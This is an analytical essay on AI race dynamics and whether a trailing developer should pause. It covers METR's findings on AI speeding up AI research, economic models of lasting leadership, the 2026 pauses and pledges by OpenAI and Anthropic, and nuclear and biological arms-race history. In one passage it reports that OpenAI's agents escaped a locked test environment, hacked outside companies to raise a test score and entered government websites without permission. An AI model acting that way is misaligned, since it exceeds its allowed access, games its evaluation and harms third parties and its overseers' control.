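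Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. It is less clear whether progress has also doubled on work that is hard to check.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to produce this extra progress. Computing power did not grow faster, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up only their labour has a weaker effect. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find,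 which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

If AI speeds up the leader's research, a follower could not match the speedup by hiring more people. It would need AI of similar quality. Suppose two developers are moving at the same speed, one six months behind the other, when the leader's speed doubles. If the follower continues at the old speed, a year later it will need 18 months to get to where the leader is at that point.

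If the follower gets the same boost six months after the leader, it will stay six months behind, but the gap in capability will double because the leader will make twice as much progress in those six months. Followers can also buy some of the boost, because leading companies sell access to many of their models. How far they fall behind therefore depends partly on how long the leader keeps its best models to itself.

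METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings do not show that Anthropic was pulling ahead of OpenAI, whose best public model was level with Anthropic's in October. The findings matter more for developers without much computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

Before METR's assessment, Arbel and Tokson doubted that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead. They expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and thought followers would soon catch up once their own AI began to improve itself. METR's results are some evidence against an early slowdown, but they cover only one year.

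### When a lead feeds on itself

The forum argument assumes that the winner takes everything once its AI passes some threshold. A lead might also become permanent gradually, through ordinary economic growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND (Sytsma, 2026), models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, with AI that can do any job a person can.

A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains help it pull further ahead and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. Sytsma tracks the gaps between the blocs in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware.

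Other forces, especially the spread of knowledge, pull the blocs together. When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, only four rates determine whether the gaps between the blocs stabilize or keep growing. Suppose that each year copying would close 40 percent of the quality gap, and the follower would close 20 percent of the gap in use. The product of these rates is 0.08. Suppose also that each unit of the gap in use adds 0.2 units a year to the quality gap, and each unit of the quality gap adds 0.3 units a year to the gap in use. The product of these rates is 0.06, which is less than 0.08, so the gaps stabilize. If the 0.3 were 0.5, the product would be 0.10 and both gaps would keep growing.

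The two gaps sustain each other, though either would shrink alone, so a lead can become permanent even without AI that rapidly improves itself. Sytsma treats this self-improvement as a second route to dominance. If better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying can offset, the quality gap grows by itself.

Investment affects how quickly a technological lead becomes an economic one. Suppose the leader's AI makes each unit of labour twice as productive as the follower's, and wider use gives the leader twice as much effective labour per person. If both blocs have the same capital per person, and capital earns a third of income, the leader's income per person is about 2.5 times the follower's. Once investors have moved capital to where it earns most, the ratio rises to four. Slow investment therefore gives the follower some time to respond. A hardware shortage can also hold the leader back,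 but it hinders the follower if the leader can pay to expand faster.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment limited early leads, while in others modest leads grew into extreme dominance. The simulations show that such dominance is possible but do not establish how likely it is. The model also omits loss of control over AI, the danger a pause is meant to reduce.

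The results give a trailing country a reason to keep racing. Sytsma finds that a follower achieves much more by acting while the gap is small, and that it can delay or prevent dominance from use and investment. Rapid self-improvement is much harder to stop once it has begun. A country that paused early, before it knew which process was at work, might give up its best chance to avoid staying behind permanently.

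### What second place is worth

Second place can still be worth something even if the gap grows. If two rivals started with equal incomes, and the leader's rose a thousandfold while the follower's rose tenfold, the leader would be 100 times richer than the follower, but the follower would still be much better off than before. It might also keep its nuclear weapons. But it could lose the ability to resist whatever the leader later decided to do.

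Arbel and Tokson argue that competition between the United States and China has no finish line. Weapons technology has always spread, and they think a country could make a military lead in AI permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening to destroy it. In business, customers can switch easily between similar models, and many care more about price, speed or reliability than about having the smartest one.

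China seems to be planning on this basis. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy of copying American models while working to catch up in chips, and suggests that China could lead in applying AI. A country doing this does not need the best model, so it has little reason to stop just because it is behind.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If a hospital or an army takes years to reorganise around a new system, a rival whose AI is six months behind may lose very little.

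These arguments are strongest for AI that people control and put to use gradually. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but their main answer is that building it would be reckless before anyone knows how to make it safe. That is a good reason not to race, but it does not show that coming second would still be valuable if somebody built it anyway.

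A laggard can have reason to keep racing without settling this dispute. In the earlier example, racing became the better choice for a laggard with no chance of winning once its own second-place AI was worth about 4 percent of the prize. Suppose the laggard is 80 percent sure that the winner will take everything, but thinks that otherwise its own AI would be worth a fifth of the prize. Its AI is then worth 4 percent of the prize on average, which is enough to make racing the better choice.

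## What leading and trailing developers have done and promised about slowing down

OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, each held back some of their most advanced work in the second half of that year. No developer further back appears to have stopped racing. The forum argument describes a different case, in which a trailing developer stops and the leader responds.

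### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
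| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

OpenAI paused after failures of its own. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. The September pause came after the company disclosed that agents had again gone beyond their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

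OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a release costs a company sales, but it slows the race less than halting training would, because the company's researchers can still learn from the model.

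No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

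*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a complete six-week stop would set a leader back about two points. Google was three points behind in October. Anthropic's actual loss is probably smaller, since it can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. At the same rate, OpenAI's eleven-day pause amounts to about half a point, too little to detect on the index.

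### Whether a rival responded

Neither company has said that it slowed down because the other did. Anthropic's delay came weeks after OpenAI had ended its September pause and resumed training. Amodei said the delay was to secure the files that contain the model and to improve its alignment.

The lack of a visible response is weak evidence about how leaders behave. OpenAI's pause was public by 28 September and over by 1 October. In that time a rival could not have verified the pause, let alone rearranged its training schedule, and OpenAI had already said it meant to resume. A rival might also have suspected that OpenAI paused training to free chips for its customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan.

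In one clear case, a company copied its rival's restraint. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman had called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei has long argued that restraint can spread in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for a trailing one.

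Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that concession to argue against Anthropic's strategy of staying in front, which also encourages others to race. A company that can raise standards from second place doesn't need to lead. By the same reasoning, a trailing developer would lose less by slowing down, because it would keep some of its influence. But giving up months of training is a much bigger sacrifice than letting in evaluators, and evidence that rivals copy easy precautions does not show that they would copy such a demanding one.

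### Promises that depend on who is ahead

A clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter is the closest any major developer has come to promising to pause while behind. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. The details would depend on the case, but according to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

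This is much looser than the forum's conditions, because a rival with a 51 percent chance of success could leave OpenAI with a large chance of its own. The clause can still make sense because it applies only to a rival whose victory OpenAI would welcome. In the earlier example, a laggard that valued losing safely half as much as winning should stop if its chance of winning was below about 7 percent. If it valued losing safely 90 percent as much, the threshold would rise to about 64 percent. OpenAI also offers to help the leader, which could reduce the danger even if the leader doesn't slow down.

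OpenAI has never stopped competing because of the clause. It decides for itself which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are, so it can avoid triggering the clause by doubting either. In 2026 it kept competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded over safety concerns and which was level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. It is hard to say which rival the clause would cover if it did not cover Anthropic that year.

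Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

If the companies trailing Anthropic paused, the first part of that test would be easier to meet. Anthropic's policy is the closest real policy to that of the forum's leader, since the company's restraint depends on how secure its position is. But two companies that are level can each say they are not in the lead, and then neither has to delay. Anthropic delayed in November without a clear lead, so its policy was not a good guide to what it would do.

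In his second essay, Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals were doing, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But a company could think its next model quite dangerous without believing that safe AI was impossible, and outsiders have no way to check what it believes.

### What the companies agreed to in September

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's first essay appeared at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and that within an hour Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed work.

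Altman and Amodei differed on the details. Altman said progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could have been, because precautions such as monitoring have significant costs, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In his account, the slower pace is a side effect of precautions. Amodei also wanted limits on the speed of progress itself. He expected some kinds of coordination between companies to raise legal problems and need government support, while Altman said OpenAI could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law. A trailing developer that stopped on its own would avoid these legal problems, since it would not be making an agreement with a competitor.

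Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. The company calls this an aspiration and accepts that such arguments cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation. Such a rule could stop a developer's training regardless of what its rivals were doing, if someone other than the developer decided whether the argument was good enough.

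The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, backed outside evaluation across the industry. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary and do not require anyone to slow down. However, the auditors will also work at trailing American companies, which could help a leader confirm that one of those companies had stopped, though no Chinese developer has signed the accord.

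### A waiting period of 14 days

Anthropic has made the most precise promise so far. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and allow an agency to extend it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that AI nobody can stop is six model generations away. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay it by only 84 days in total, even if no other progress took place during the waits. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives a delay of 12 to 18 months.

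Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If Anthropic kept releasing models at that pace, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for less than a fifth of the time. A 75-day wait would keep it out until its successor was ready, so Anthropic's researchers would always be working with the previous generation, a real handicap against a rival that didn't wait.

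Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without assurances that its competitors will do the same, and says a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Amodei would dispute that Anthropic is on such a course, since he thinks careful development can make the risks very small. If Anthropic would accept a wait of at least 60 days under a common rule, competition may be shortening its wait for each model by at least 46 days, to the current 14. Part of that difference may have other causes, because Anthropic also describes its wait as an experiment that it may lengthen.

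### A common ceiling on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Developers would need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

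OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining alone. OpenAI reports its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76. Under the proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

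Under such a ceiling, the leader would stop first, and the followers could catch up before they also had to wait. This resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model more than a pause started by a trailing developer. A trailing developer has an obvious reason to accept the ceiling, because it would lose nothing until it caught up. The leader would have to trust its rivals not to exceed the ceiling once they reached it.

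Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published the company's figures but raised two problems with the measure. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. And if developers capped pretraining alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures show how much progress a ceiling on pretraining could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If a point on that index is worth about the same as a point on Epoch AI's, the difference equals roughly eleven months of recent progress, all of it from later training. Kaplan's post also mentions outside evaluators working inside the companies, a check that The Rupture Brief notes is missing from OpenAI's proposals. The two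 leaders had moved from agreeing that they should slow down to arguing about how to measure a slowdown, which is some progress, but neither was yet bound by any commitment the other could check.

### What trailing developers have said

Musk endorsed a plan for the whole industry to slow down, but xAI announced no pause of its own, so his support is not an example of a trailing developer volunteering to stop. A company that is behind gives up little by supporting a general slowdown, and it gains ground if the leaders slow down first.

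Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was also behind, opposed a coordinated slowdown. His stated view of AI's future is more optimistic than his rivals', so he may not meet the forum's third condition. Someone who sees little risk of an AI takeover gains almost nothing when the leader takes more care, even if they are certain they will lose the race.

Employees are more willing than their employers to talk about stopping. The Pacing the Frontier petition drew more than 1,300 signers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming surge in AI progress to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The petition says that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman says OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, so it is not fully independent of the companies on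 this point. The petition shows that many employees want a joint slowdown, but it isn't a survey, so it doesn't show what share of them do or how many would want their own company to stop first.

Chinese developers have the most reason to expect to lose, and they have shown the least sign of stopping. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment of alarm. Amodei does not expect China to slow down voluntarily. He thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. In September the White House took a smaller step and moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could one day use it to report that a developer had stopped, but not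 to prove it.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Some critics think the leaders are asking for a slowdown because it would suit them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he wrote his first essay, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they apply to.

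Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on who slows down. If a common rule halved every developer's speed, Google would still be three points behind on Epoch AI's index, but it would need about four months instead of two to cover that distance, so the leader would stay in front for longer. A leader that delays its own work while the others carry on loses some of its lead.

By Sacks's test, the companies have partly answered the charge. Both took steps that the law did not require and that helped their rivals, if only by days or weeks. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Altman put off plans to sell shares that year, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company.

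Self-interest can also produce real restraint. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it doesn't choose, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to make the most advanced AI illegal. But the motive matters to a trailing developer, because a leader that slows down for fear of new laws may speed up again once that fear passes, even if no competitor is trying to catch up.

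The charge also affects how the leader would respond to a trailing developer's pause. OpenAI said in its November essay that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A leader that helped persuade its last serious competitor to give up would have trouble reconciling that view with the loss of competition, and competition authorities might also scrutinize its role.

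### Would a leader slow down if its pursuers stopped?

Nobody has tested this directly, because no pursuer has stopped. The best evidence is what the leaders say holds them back.

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping or pausing AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first concerns rivals, so the other two would remain even if Chinese developers stopped and proved that they had.

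He does argue that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. A Chinese pause would let them slow down further, by the length of the pause.

But in November 2026 the limit does not seem to have determined Anthropic's choice. The best Chinese model was about six months behind, and Anthropic delayed its pretraining by only six weeks. When Amodei called that delay substantial, the rivals he mentioned were other American companies. A pause by a Chinese developer would therefore have loosened a limit that Anthropic was nowhere near reaching. A pause by OpenAI or Google might have made more difference, but they had the most to lose by pausing, and neither was far enough behind to meet the laggard's conditions.

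Investors also press developers not to slow down, and that pressure would remain even if every rival stopped. Martin notes that AI companies' share prices fell in the week of Amodei's first essay, and regards this reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. In this respect, the leaders look more like the profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model than like the forum's leader, whose only goal is to finish first.

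The pauses of 2026 support the laggard's second condition, that the leader will not slow down enough for the laggard to overtake it. They lasted eleven days and six weeks, both much shorter than the gap between the leaders and China. But Anthropic's six-week delay was most of Google's gap of about two months, so it gave Google more reason to keep going than if Anthropic had never paused.

They also show that leaders will slow down a little even with rivals close behind. That is encouraging for safety, but it weakens the case for a trailing developer to pause. If Anthropic would have waited six weeks anyway, and a trailing developer's exit led it to wait eight, that developer would have given up its place in the race for two more weeks of delay.

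## Historical rivals who stopped, or did not

No trailing AI developer has yet stopped racing, but rivals in earlier arms races have stopped or seriously considered it. The four cases here concern nuclear and biological weapons. The United States was ahead in the first three and probably in the fourth.

| Case | Who stopped first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Germany, without announcing it | The United States built and used the bomb |
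| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Nobody | Both sides built it |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union | The United States stopped seven months later |
| Biological weapons, 1969–92 | The United States | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |

### The atomic bomb after Germany gave up

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme, largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany was far behind. In 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its physicists continued work on a small reactor instead. Most historians think the Germans overestimated the difficulty and lacked the resources, though a few writers have suggested that Werner Heisenberg, the best known of the physicists, deliberately held the work back.

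For about two years, the Americans kept racing to build an atomic bomb without knowing that Germany, which was behind, had already stopped trying to build one. Scientists travelling with the Allied armies found the first good evidence of this in November 1944, in papers that a German physicist had left in Strasbourg.

The discovery did not slow the project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. In *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, Wellerstein (2012) writes that nobody with the authority to drop the bomb seems to have agonised over it beforehand.

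Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with a British team, left it. *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post on his departure, calls him the only scientist to quit on moral grounds. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he resigned as soon as he learned, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had long since abandoned their bomb. An interview summary from Digital Commonwealth gives a slightly different reason, that the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. The authorities nearly blocked his departure, drew up a file accusing him of spying, and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, so his colleagues never heard them.

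Unlike the forum's leader, the American government had reasons to hurry besides the German threat. It was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It also had little reason to think that waiting would make the bomb safer for Americans. The case shows that a leader can keep going after its rival drops out, but it is weak evidence of what a leader that fears its own technology would do.

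### The advice not to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. York (1975) notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that this was four years and six weeks after the first American test, and that most American atomic scientists had predicted a gap of four or five years. Officials were still astonished. Some officials and scientists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be up to 1,000 times as powerful.

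The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but it advised against making one. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that America's existing atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if it did.

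The two other members present, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the President to invite all nations to pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. Their reasoning was close to the forum's conditions for a leader. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and they thought the United States could very probably detect a programme that had reached a test. If another country broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

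This warning would have come late, because a first test comes near the end of development. The United States might have been years behind by the time it noticed. Fermi and Rabi could accept that only because they thought the country would be safe in second place.

According to York, supporters of the hydrogen bomb believed that Soviet success was only a matter of time and that holding back would make America a second-class power at best. President Truman sided with them in January 1950.

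The proposed restraint was also quite narrow. The committee had recommended making more atomic bombs and strongly favoured research on "boosting", which uses a small fusion reaction to make an atomic bomb more efficient. A Soviet observer could have taken this for a disguised hydrogen bomb programme.

Nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to a pledge. An essay in the New York Review of Books argues that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, since neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and would have carried on either way. York notes that both countries began high-priority programmes around the turn of 1950, after studying the subject for years,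 which suggests that the Soviet decision did not depend on Truman's.

### What an American delay would have cost

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his example. The table shows when each side would have tested its first true hydrogen bomb, the kind that designers can make as large as they like.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
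|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives the United States holds back until August 1953, when the Soviet Union tests a large bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion. The Americans detect the test and start a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. York thinks a later one would have taken the same time or a little less, because computers had improved and work on boosting would have continued. In the meantime the United States would have had an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

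The two alternatives differ in how much the Soviet Union learned from the American test of 1952. York thinks it learned a good deal, even if only that a much better design existed, and that it would otherwise have needed some years longer. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews go further in a 1990 article, republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). They argue that fallout from the test may have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel burned under strong compression. They found that British scientists had learned the same thing from the debris of a Soviet test. But Wellerstein notes that the Soviets later claimed to have bungled their analysis of the American fallout, and that historians still dispute when and how the Soviets found the design.

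If York is right about this, a leader that stops also slows its follower. Some writers now expect that Chinese AI developers that learn from American models would also slow if American developers stopped.

Even in York's worst case, the Soviet Union would have had the hydrogen bomb at most five months before the United States. He thinks this would hardly have mattered, because going from a first test to a large number of usable weapons usually takes several years. Wellerstein adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 fission weapons and the Soviet Union had 200.

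Wellerstein broadly agrees with York but questions his timeline for a later American programme, because Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the successful hydrogen bomb design in March 1951, during the crash programme, and might not have found it so soon without one. If a later programme had taken a year longer than York allows, the Soviet Union could have been up to 17 months ahead in the worst case.

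York's argument depends on second place being tolerable. He thought a delay had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement to limit hydrogen bombs, but that the benefit of an agreement would have justified a small risk. The risk was small because atomic bombs would have protected the loser. In the forum argument, arriving five months late would be total defeat. The hydrogen bomb case therefore supports a pause by a leader with a good fallback much more strongly than a pause by a leader without one.

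### The Soviet halt of 1958

The nuclear test moratorium comes closest of the four cases to a pause by the trailing side. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had fewer weapons than the United States and had done fewer tests, announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so it gave up little by stopping and embarrassed its rival.

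*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the American response. President Eisenhower kept testing at first but agreed to a conference of experts on how to detect secret tests. On 21 August the experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same.

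By then the Soviet halt was close to collapse. The Americans had tested all summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September before both sides stopped. In an extract from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Sakharov recalls proposing that his government hold off for at least a year and use computers and modelling to design weapons that it could deploy untested. Under that plan, weapons development would have continued during the halt in testing.

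The leader followed the laggard here, but not for the forum's reason. Eisenhower was responding to public fear of fallout and to pressure from the Soviet announcement. Nothing suggests that he stopped testing because being ahead made him feel safer, and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to protect the American lead. Eisenhower also waited until experts told him he could detect cheating, which supports the condition that the leader must know if the laggard restarts.

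### How the moratorium ended

The monitoring posts were never set up because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In 1961 the United States cut its demand from 20 inspections a year to 12, while the Soviet Union would accept three. France, a third competitor, tested a bomb in April 1961, and the Soviet negotiator warned that further French tests might force his country to resume testing.

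Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would start again. Only Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. On 26 July Khrushchev met John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament. In the Soviet minutes, the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he says his scientists want to test a 100-megaton bomb and that he has told them the Americans may go first. He also repeats what he told Kennedy in June, that if the United States began testing, "we will follow you", without mentioning that he had already decided to resume testing.

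American officials were preoccupied instead with the possibility that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, records a long argument over whether it was. The physicist Edward Teller said publicly that it had been doing so since the moratorium began, but Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, did not believe it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was getting ready to test in the open. An intelligence estimate of 7 September, the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), concluded that it had been preparing its test sites "for many months".

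The United States had only hours of warning. On 30 August, American monitors in Cyprus picked up a report that referred to a decision to carry out nuclear explosions. The Soviet news agency TASS was sending it to newspapers in Central Asia with instructions not to publish it until the next day. Chandlee says in *Scooping the Soviet Press* that TASS had filed the report almost five hours before the public announcement. The first explosion followed on 1 September.

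The Soviet Union then carried out 45 tests in 65 days. The United States had dismantled most of its testing facilities during the moratorium. Its first test after the moratorium, on 15 September, was a small underground explosion in Nevada, and it did not resume atmospheric testing until the following April. Political reluctance caused some of the delay, but Ogle's book describes the return to testing as technically agonising and very costly.

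Kennedy's government restarted nuclear testing within 15 days of the Soviet Union, which counts against the worry that a leader that pauses might refuse to restart when it should. The leader's main difficulty was that it had let its ability to test decay while the laggard kept its own in good order. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* reported that American reviews found the Soviet Union had made large advances in two months of testing, particularly towards missile defence. The United States still kept its overall lead in weapons.

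The moratorium also broke down partly for reasons that had little to do with the weapons. According to the estimate of 7 September, military needs carried weight, but the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. A trailing developer that has stopped in good faith could likewise start again because of an unrelated dispute.

### Biological weapons and a secret programme

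In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, but might be a cheap source of power for a country without them.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed, opening for signature in 1972 and coming into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its founding members. The treaty banned developing and possessing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

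At almost the same time, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up a network of laboratories called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. Firm evidence of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Outside monitoring lagged the programme by about 15 years.

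Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union cheated. American intelligence had used double agents to feed it false reports of secret American weapons work, and Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that this may have convinced Soviet leaders that Nixon's renunciation was a sham. If he is right, the United States, which was ahead, undermined its own pause by making the Soviet Union doubt it. Others give more weight to Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind in genetics and could get money for modern laboratories by promising the army new weapons.

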